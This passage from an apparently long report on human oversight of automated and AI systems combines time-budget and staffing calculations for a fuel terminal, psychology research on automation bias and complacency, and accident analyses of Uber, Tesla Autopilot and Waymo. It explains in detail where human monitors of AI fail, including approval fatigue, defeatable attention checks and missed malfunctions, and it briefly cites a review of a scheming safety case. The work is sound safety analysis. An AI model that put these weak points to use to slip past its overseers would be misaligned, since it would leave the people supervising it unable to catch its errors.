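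The 15 minutes need checking too, because they depend on the pumping rate and the height of the alarm. The Process Safety Leadership Group works through an example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. Fifteen minutes of flow is 300 cubic metres, which raises the level by 0.6 metres, so the alarm would have to sound at least that far below the overfill level. If the site later installs a pump that delivers 1,800 cubic metres an hour, the tank fills those 0.6 metres in ten minutes, which is not enough for an operator who needs 11.

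In the group's example, the high-level alarm is 0.28 metres below the overfill level, which leaves seven minutes between the alarm and an overfill. The example allows five minutes for the operator to respond, with an automatic trip as a backup. The invented operator would be too slow for that tank. Lowering the alarm would give the operator more time but reduce the tank's usable capacity, and an alarm too close to the normal filling level goes off when nothing is wrong.

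Estimates of the time needed are less reliable than estimates of the time available. The NRC (2016), in guidance for staff who review human factors at nuclear plants, accepts estimates from interviews, past events, mock-ups, computer models and expert panels, but warns that expert judgement can be biased. It asks for a separate estimate for each part of the task, such as acknowledging an alarm or checking that a valve is open, and an account of how communication and travel affect the total. The Process Safety Leadership Group says assessment teams commonly make the mistake of assuming that a response will be quick because the correct response is obvious to them. The team should picture a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen this alarm.

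Published times for operator actions may not apply to a new control room. A US standard, ANSI/ANS 58.8, covers time limits for manual actions at nuclear plants, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists a 2019 edition. In 2016 the NRC cautioned that the intervals in the earlier edition might be inaccurate for newer designs because they had been validated with analogue controls. An operator who must first work out what an AI was trying to do may need even longer.

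The budget also needs a margin. One method the NRC accepts sets the margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. At the terminal, a credible error is to believe the AI's mistaken diagnosis of a sensor fault and press reset. If the operator takes six minutes to notice that the reset has not worked and return to the correct response, the four-minute margin is too small, even with a single alarm. For nuclear plants, the NRC looks more closely at any action with a margin of less than about 30 minutes. That guidance does not bind a fuel terminal, but it suggests that a four-minute margin should not pass without closer scrutiny.

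The method also works at shorter timescales. Saghafian and colleagues cite a 2019 review of automated driving which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over a vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 750 metres in that time. If a design gives a distracted driver ten seconds' warning, an assessor can question it without a track test.

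### Outputs per hour against minutes per review

When a person reviews a stream of AI outputs, the assessor compares the number of outputs per hour with the minutes needed to review each one:

reviewers needed = outputs per hour × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has per hour.

Suppose an AI in an engineering office drafts 20 relief-valve calculations an hour, and an engineer needs 12 minutes to check one properly. Each hour of output then takes 240 minutes to check. If an engineer can spend 45 minutes of every hour on checking, the office needs six engineers. With only one, the backlog grows by about 16 calculations an hour, unless the engineer cuts each check to just over two minutes. An assessor who finds one reviewer and no backlog should ask how the reviewer keeps up.

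The company could have the reviewer look at only a selection. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this can help the reviewer concentrate, but, as with escalation, the assessor then has to examine whatever makes the selection.

The NRC's method for judging minimum staffing starts from the most demanding conditions the plant might face, since averages can hide an overload. The analyst lists the main tasks, adds the related and unrelated tasks that could come up at the same time, assigns them all to particular people, and judges whether the workload is acceptable. The first hour of an event is typically the worst, because extra staff have not yet arrived. The NRC also notes that a crew can complete every task on time and still be in a "fragile" position, unable to handle one more complication.

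Suppose one operator at the terminal supervises two tanks, and a shared fault makes both levels rise together. He notices both alarms within two minutes. If he deals with the tanks in turn, at nine minutes each, he closes the first valve at minute 11 and the second at minute 20, five minutes after that tank has overflowed. Adding a second tank to an operator's screen therefore changes the safeguard on both tanks.

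The formula does not detect when an operator has too little work, so someone with one alarm a year passes easily. The NRC also counts too little work as a risk in highly automated plants.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not catch errors. The Process Safety Leadership Group says that anyone who claims a benefit from checking should explain in writing why the checker would succeed where the first person failed. It describes four levels of dependence, from a checker who has no particular reason to spot the error to one who is sufficiently independent and whose check is designed to highlight it. If nobody can justify the claim, the group advises giving the check no credit. The group had human checkers in mind, but such an explanation is just as useful when an AI produced the first answer. An engineer who checks a relief-valve calculation using only the input data the AI selected will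 probably miss a wrong input.

### Writing the whole arrangement down

By this stage the evidence is spread across wiring diagrams, rosters and timelines. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording it in one place. The user chooses which parts of the oversight to cover, identifies who is responsible for each, describes the arrangement, and then sets out the oversight process step by step.

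The description has two layers. The task layer covers the task and its risks, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. For the terminal, the AI entry would record that the system reads one level gauge, commands the inlet valve without approval, and cannot tell a frozen gauge from a steady level. The organisation entry would record who orders transfers and who can cancel them.

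The oversight layer covers the task of supervising, any technology that supports it, the personnel, and their organisation. The terminal's alarm belongs here. The template has one line for the ways such tools can fail and another for the risks of oversight itself. Under the latter, Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors, and the controllers' heavy workload.

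The process has four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In the operator's version, the operator might watch the level trend every ten minutes during a transfer, treat a disagreement between the gauges as a real rise until someone proves otherwise, close the valve without calling the supervisor, and confirm that the flow has stopped. The company would write separate versions for an engineer who reviews the logs each month and might have the AI retrained, and for a compliance officer who checks that the site meets its legal duties.

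Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also found that good answers need input from people who do the job, people who understand the technology and people who know the governance rules. Members of the author team completed the examples themselves, so the trial shows that the template can prompt useful questions, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents.

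A completed template can also be vague. In the hiring example, the entry on decisions is that overseers should act according to their training, duties and discretion. That may be reasonable for judging job applicants, but at the terminal it would leave the assessor with no step to time. The template has an entry for how often monitoring happens but none for how long a response takes, so the time budget should accompany the template.

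Large AI developers can leave the same gap. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They found that this one did not adequately specify what the oversight regime consisted of in practice. The reviewers had little contact with the company, which may have a fuller description internally. But an outsider could not tell from the published version who would review which outputs or how quickly, and so could not begin the calculations above.

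### What a desk check cannot show

The NRC's fire guidance distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. If a crew completes an action in time on one attempt out of three, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. An 11-minute total on paper supports at most the claim that the action is feasible. The operator's probability of failure on demand needs a separate analysis.

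A review on paper also misses small obstacles that use up the time margin. The NRC mentions locked doors, stiff handwheels and trouble with communication equipment. The piping diagram may show a second valve that the operator could close by hand, but not that the handwheel has rusted or that someone has parked a trailer in front of it. An assessor can find some of these problems by walking the route with the operator and timing it.

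The NRC therefore treats the paper analysis as the first of four phases for actions that a nuclear plant's safety analysis relies on. Independent reviewers then check the analysis, operating crews perform the actions in a simulator, and the plant monitors whether crews can still perform them. If crews cannot meet the time limit, the NRC advises considering automation. The terminal's owner may not have a simulator, but can still arrange a live trial.

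The least certain figure in the terminal's time budget is probably the two minutes for noticing the alarm. The assessor can confirm from the drawings that the alarm is loud enough and from the roster that someone is in the room. Neither document shows how that person will respond at three in the morning, after years in which almost every alarm turned out to be nothing.

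## Predicting what people do when the AI is usually right

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have put people in roughly the terminal operator's position. They set up an automatic system that nearly always works, let it fail, and count how many people notice. These experiments show which conditions make people stop checking, and an assessor can look for some of those conditions on a roster or a screen mock-up. The experiments can't give the operator's *p*, because none of them lasts ten years.

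### Watching a machine with a steady record

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

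After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people using one with variable reliability. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so people seem to stop checking a machine when it is predictable, even if it isn't very good. This is a problem for engineers because they normally want predictable equipment.

The result disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes and each contained failures, whereas a terminal operator may watch for years without seeing one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the old finding, cited by Bainbridge, that people cannot watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. It is better evidence of how other work affects monitoring. An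 operator who books in road tankers during a transfer is more like the participants who had other tasks and missed failures.

### Silence and bad advice

The 1993 experiment measured missed failures. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA, also wanted to know what people do when an aid gives a wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes an experiment with 80 students, which her group published in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone.

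Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
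|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 2.4 of the six events on average, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. The difference shows that these omission errors came from having the aid. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed 3.9 of the six on average, even though a gauge or map they knew to be accurate contradicted them. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and 23 per cent made all six.

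The aid still produced a net gain of five correct responses in a hundred. A company could honestly report that improvement, but the total counts every event equally. The aid led to 11.2 more correct responses where it worked and 6.2 fewer where it failed, so it would have done net harm if an error on the 12 failure events did about twice as much harm as an error elsewhere. At a fuel terminal, the events that the AI gets wrong may well include the only ones that can cause an overflow.

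The students followed the aid even though they believed, on average, that it was only about 81 per cent reliable (the true figure was 94 per cent). They also followed it despite the researchers' warning, which was the kind that might satisfy Article 14's clause on automation bias.

Students pressing buttons in an experiment have little at stake, so it matters whether professionals make the same errors. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots used to computerised "glass" cockpits in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. They found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planned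 one, because pilots who are already careful may be the ones who feel accountable. It therefore gives a company little reason to expect that a new sign-off form will make people more careful.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember cues that had not been there, describing the indications they would have expected to see. Similarly, an operator who presses reset without checking the second gauge may later sincerely report that it looked steady. Screen logs and direct observation are therefore better evidence than interviews of whether operators consult that gauge.

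### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and explained both as effects of how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch them all. If one task is automated and has gone well, checking it seldom turns up anything useful, while the manual tasks get visibly worse when neglected. The person therefore shifts attention to the manual tasks. Each hour without a problem seems to confirm that this was sensible, so the person checks the automated task even less.

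This explains why participants in the 1993 study did well when they only had to monitor, since nothing else competed for their attention. It also explains why a variable routine kept people alert, because they kept finding failures when they looked.

Commission errors need further explanation, because the contrary evidence may be on the screen in front of the person. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people may fail to look up the evidence or may look at it without taking it in. At the terminal, the first operator never opens the second gauge's display. The second operator opens it and sees the number, but presses reset because the AI has already blamed the alarm on a faulty sensor. A better screen layout might help the first operator but would help the second less.

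The review concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and crews of two still showed it.

Supervisors of AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on a computer, face an extreme version of the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve step after step stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests or that the agent will do what its plan describes. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail when the tests omit the same case that the agent overlooked.

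### More help, harder recovery

A designer can automate a job to different degrees. The system may only collect and analyse information, it may recommend an action, or it may carry the action out. In 2014 a group of human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

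More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take the task back (−0.34, from nine). Awareness of the situation also decreased (−0.29, from 11). The group called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

The trade-off looked much sharper where designers moved from automating the analysis to automating the choice of action. Across the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure calls for some caution because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery. The suggested explanation is that people who still have to choose the action must keep track of what the process is doing, which is plausible.

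Suppose the terminal's owner is choosing between two displays. One shows both gauge readings and marks that they disagree. The other decides which gauge is faulty and recommends a reset. On this evidence, the second display would probably make ordinary nights easier but leave the operator worse prepared when the diagnosis is wrong. The correlations are based on ranks, so they don't show how much worse. They also don't support the idea that some middle degree of automation is safe, since the group found no level below which the extra help had no downside.

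### Doctors and a failing AI

Medicine supplies much of the recent evidence, partly because researchers can give doctors recorded cases with known answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

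The physicians' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong about all ten sounds in the last block, so the physicians rejected more than half of its bad advice. They would still have done better without the AI. From the second block onwards, they were less accurate with it than physicians who had not yet seen its answer.

In the final block, the AI was wrong every time, and the researchers had paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. This matters for a company that expects its reviewers to report when an AI starts to go wrong, because these physicians could reject individual answers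 without concluding that the system had failed.

The trial also tested a popular precaution by requiring half the physicians to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. They could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this group to catch more errors, but averaged over the session, the two groups did equally well. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52 per cent and the other group scored 65 per cent. With 24 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, that gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but the trial provides no evidence that it helps.

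The study does show how the physicians lost accuracy. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's output, stayed about equally good throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell and many abandoned correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. This is a problem for serial review in which people answer first and can revise after seeing the AI's output, but less of a problem for a parallel arrangement, where nobody can revise.

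The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. The physicians also had no patient to examine. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a decline to zero, which would probably make them harder to notice.

An earlier experiment on mammograms shows how much experience helps. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

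| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a company that looked only at routine results would see no reason to prefer experienced readers. The experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group made the wrong call on more than half of those cases. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the table can't be used to predict how many cancers such a system would cause radiologists to miss in practice.

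### Does the kind of task matter?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of question, using 1,886 items from nine existing tests and more than 420 members of the public. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. For the items on which the AI was least confident, people also answered after seeing its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

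| Task | Items | Person alone | Person with suggestions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by searching | 20 | 32% | 37% | 30% |
| Questions about a long text | 16 | 35% | 54% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 20% | 27% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 36% | 44% | 33% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 6 | 22% | 44% | 83% |
| All items, including three other tests | 122 | 28% | 38% | 38% |

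With so few items in each row, the differences between tasks could easily be chance, so the overall results are more informative. The AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on items it had answered correctly. On items it had answered wrongly, where an overseer's job is to catch the error, the gain was five points, which was not statistically significant. People had improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers.

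Xu and colleagues also read through individual cases and found that the AI's suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to one passage in a long document. Suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, where people used them as a shortcut. People also tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. An engineering office that asks an AI for two possible causes of a pressure rise should not assume the reviewer will weigh them equally.

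People and the AI tended to miss different things. In conversations that might involve deception, people were better at recognising manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats. When searching for facts, people did well on questions they could answer with one lookup, and the AI did better on questions that required combining several facts. An assessor should therefore ask which of the AI's likely errors fall within the reviewer's experience. A terminal operator may know that no ship was due that night but be unable to tell whether a software filter has smoothed the level signal too heavily.

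### What fades with disuse

In all these experiments, people brought their existing skills to the task. Someone who works with a reliable AI for years may lose those skills, as Bainbridge predicted. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced it, and found that the doctors' detection rate fell by about six percentage points.

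eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* puts the number of examinations without AI at 1,443, which is a respectable sample. But the study was observational. The total number of procedures rose over the same period, and some experts told of in the same article think that fatigue played a part. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI for several months, so the drop is consistent with lost skill but does not prove it.

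Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported a study finding that pilots who rely too much on cockpit automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. This suggests that the skill most at risk at the terminal is working out whether a rising level is real. The time budget allowed four minutes for that diagnosis and left a margin of four, so an operator who has come to take twice as long would use up the whole margin.

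This kind of decline would not show up in the record of a plant that runs well. Operators' performance with the AI may even improve over the same years. To detect the decline, someone has to repeatedly measure what operators can do without the AI.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject automation that is right. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" in *Humans and Automation* (1997) and named false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is.

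Suppose the terminal's high-level alarm sounds falsely once a month and the AI loses control of the level once in ten years. The operator then hears 120 false alarms for every real one, so an operator who ignored every alarm would be right 120 times out of 121. Urging operators to take alarms seriously does not change that ratio, and each false alarm slightly strengthens their expectation that the next one will be false too.

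Doctors show the same tendency. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so a physician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90 per cent. The physicians scored 81 per cent, so they must have rejected about one in ten of the AI's correct recommendations, or more if they ever caught its one error.

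Trust can also collapse after a single bad experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range. Ten of the studies described over-reliance or a related bias, while others found dismissed alerts and low trust. An assessment should cover both too much trust and too little, because one operator can make both errors within a few minutes. For example, he might ignore an alarm because it is usually false, then accept the AI's diagnosis of a faulty sensor because it is usually right.

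For a safeguard against overflow, dismissing a true alarm is more dangerous than stopping a transfer unnecessarily. The harm from unnecessary stops is harder to see. If operators stop every transfer that looks slightly odd, managers will eventually press them to stop fewer, and operators may then hesitate when a transfer does need to be stopped.

### The quarrel over "complacency"

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator with many things to monitor should seldom check the ones that rarely fail. To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator must establish how often the operator should have checked and then show that he checked less often. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks as often as he should will miss events that happen between checks.

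If the high-level alarm at the terminal has failed, the operator can only discover the rising level by looking at the screen. Responding takes nine of the 15 minutes before an overflow, so he has to notice within the first six.

| The operator looks every | Chance of looking in time |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 20% |

An operator who checked the trend every ten minutes, exactly as instructed, would still miss four in ten such events, and an investigator might then call him complacent. Checking every six minutes would catch them all, but with 100 ten-hour transfers a year, that would take 100,000 checks in a decade to find one event. Few people would keep that up, and it is hard to call the rest negligent.

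Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more general criticism in 2004. They grouped complacency with other "folk models" in human factors, labels that sound like explanations but only rename what happened. An investigator might say that the operator missed the rising level because he was complacent, when the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed it. Such an explanation cannot be disproved, and it directs attention to the operator's character when the fault may lie in the job.

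Defenders of the concept responded by measuring checking directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) recorded which readings people called up before accepting an automated diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. This supplies the standard Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It also removes the circularity, because the researcher can observe poor checking before anything goes wrong.

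Skitka's results also count against the kindest interpretation, which is that students with the aid sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. If they had, they should have tracked the target better than students without the aid. They did not track it significantly better, so they seem to have wasted some of the attention they saved.

The critics are right about blame, but people do check less than the risk requires, as the defenders say. For the tank, an assessor needs to know how often the operator checks and how often he would need to. A company can establish both figures without deciding whether anyone is at fault. If nobody could sustain the required rate, the company has to change the design.

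### From students and doctors to plant operators

The direction of these findings probably holds for trained operators too. Students, pilots and radiologists all made these errors, and expertise only partly reduced them. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the only three experiments with experts showed the same trade-off as those with students. If a company objects that its operators are professionals, that is a reason to expect a smaller effect, but not to rule one out.

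The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to the terminal. The students' aid failed at 12 events in 100, and the heart-sound AI was wrong on half of all the sounds. The terminal's AI fails far less often, which should make people check it less, so the experiments may overstate how well an operator would catch its errors. But a real operator also has an alarm, a written procedure and colleagues, and knows that a mistake could start a fire, all of which should help them catch more errors. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

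The ambiguity of the evidence also matters. A heart murmur is ambiguous, so physicians who are unsure of their own hearing have some reason to defer to a machine. A tank operator looking at two gauges that disagree doesn't face that kind of ambiguity, and is closer to Skitka's students, who had accurate instruments in view and often failed to use them. The medical results apply better to an engineer reviewing an AI's hazard analysis, who also judges one case at a time with the AI's answer on the screen. The results from Xu and colleagues are the least transferable, because their participants were members of the public answering questions outside their expertise.

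Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experiments like these can predict performance there. Like the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and they would rather base design principles on observations of real work. Research on partly automated driving partly supports their caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings from earlier studies. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and the studies also disagreed about whether it changed drivers' mental workload.

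If they are right, neither a terminal's owner nor a critic can rely on a number from another industry, whether reassuring or alarming. Both would need records from the terminal's own control room, such as how often operators open the second gauge's display during a transfer and what they do in the first two minutes after an alarm.

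## Learning from accidents in which the human check failed

The AI at the invented terminal loses control of the level once in ten years, so the control room's own records may contain no real failures. Accidents elsewhere provide some of the missing evidence. The people in them were doing real jobs, and investigators could often reconstruct what they saw and when, sometimes to a fraction of a second.

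An accident report that stops at "human error" is of little use to an assessor. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, treat human error as the starting point for analysis. The investigator reconstructs the events and what the people involved understood at the time, then examines the barriers, the organisation and the regulator. The most useful finding for an assessor is usually an assumption about the person that turned out to be false.

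### Tempe: a driver with no warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency. The company's plan depended on her recognising a hazard in time.

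The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
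| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision, suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed, no alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
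| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator a chance to take over, but no alert told her that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it by then, so the software planned to slow down gently.

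An alert at the start of the delay would have given the operator 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds, because the pedestrian was visible well before the software identified the danger. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to notice, without any prompt, that the car was not responding to someone in the road. That is error detection, although the arrangement looked like a handover.

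She was poorly placed to do that. The cabin camera showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

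The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The objection that "complacency" only renames the failure is weaker here, because the camera recorded where she was looking. But the term may not cover all of her behaviour, since it describes a gradual decline in checking and the show began before the car reached the public road.

Uber had also removed safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and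 assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, reached a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

Until the autumn before the crash, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. After installing a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or noticed that the driver was looking at a phone.

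Uber could have discovered the problem from its own recordings. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, and usually did so only after someone had reported an infraction. These checks still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding that many violators through such infrequent checks should have led Uber to suspect that the job was hard to do attentively, not just that it had hired some careless people.

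When Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on. It had also restored the second operator and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Autopilot: passing the attention check

Uber's operator was a trained employee, but Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, depends on constant supervision by ordinary drivers. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the US road safety regulator NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were inconclusive. In the remaining 467, the car had hit something in its path (211 crashes), lost grip on a slippery road (145), or left its lane after the driver apparently switched off the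 steering by accident (111). NHTSA counted 14 deaths in these crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. Where records showed the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

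Before the recall, Tesla's Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention mainly from the force of their hands on the steering wheel. NHTSA found that drivers who met the company's criteria still crashed. The criteria relied on the false assumption that a driver who responds to the car's prompts is watching the road. A terminal could make the same mistake by asking its operator to press a button every ten minutes. A complete record of button presses would show that the operator was in the room and awake, but not that he had looked at the level.

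Autopilot's steering also discouraged drivers from taking part. It resisted manual adjustments and switched off if the driver pushed hard enough, but the speed control stayed on. A driver who meant to make a small correction could therefore take over all the steering without realising it. NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes that followed this kind of takeover, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

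The review covered only crashes, so it cannot measure what share of hazards Autopilot drivers miss. A driver who saw a stopped lorry and braked in time would not appear in it. NHTSA based its case that the design was defective on how similar and avoidable the crashes were, and on a comparison with other manufacturers, in which it called Tesla an "industry outlier".

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the regulator, NHTSA, and changed the warnings to drivers through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes. NHTSA's testers had covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test was narrow, since most drivers presumably leave the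 camera uncovered, but it shows how easily someone could defeat the improvement.

Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator also asked how Tesla had used human behaviour to test the recall's effectiveness. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Whether or not that is fair, an assessor should put the regulator's question to any supplier that fixes an oversight problem by adding a warning. Answering it requires data on what drivers did after the warning, not just a description of the warning.

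NHTSA has since turned to Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the agency has upgraded an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes five collisions with stopped vehicles that involved comma.ai's driver-assistance system and resemble crashes in the Autopilot review. Neither investigation has yet established that the human check failed.

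### Austin: a wrong answer from a remote agent

A person may supervise a driverless car remotely. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. According to the NTSB's account, the car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car did not hit anyone.

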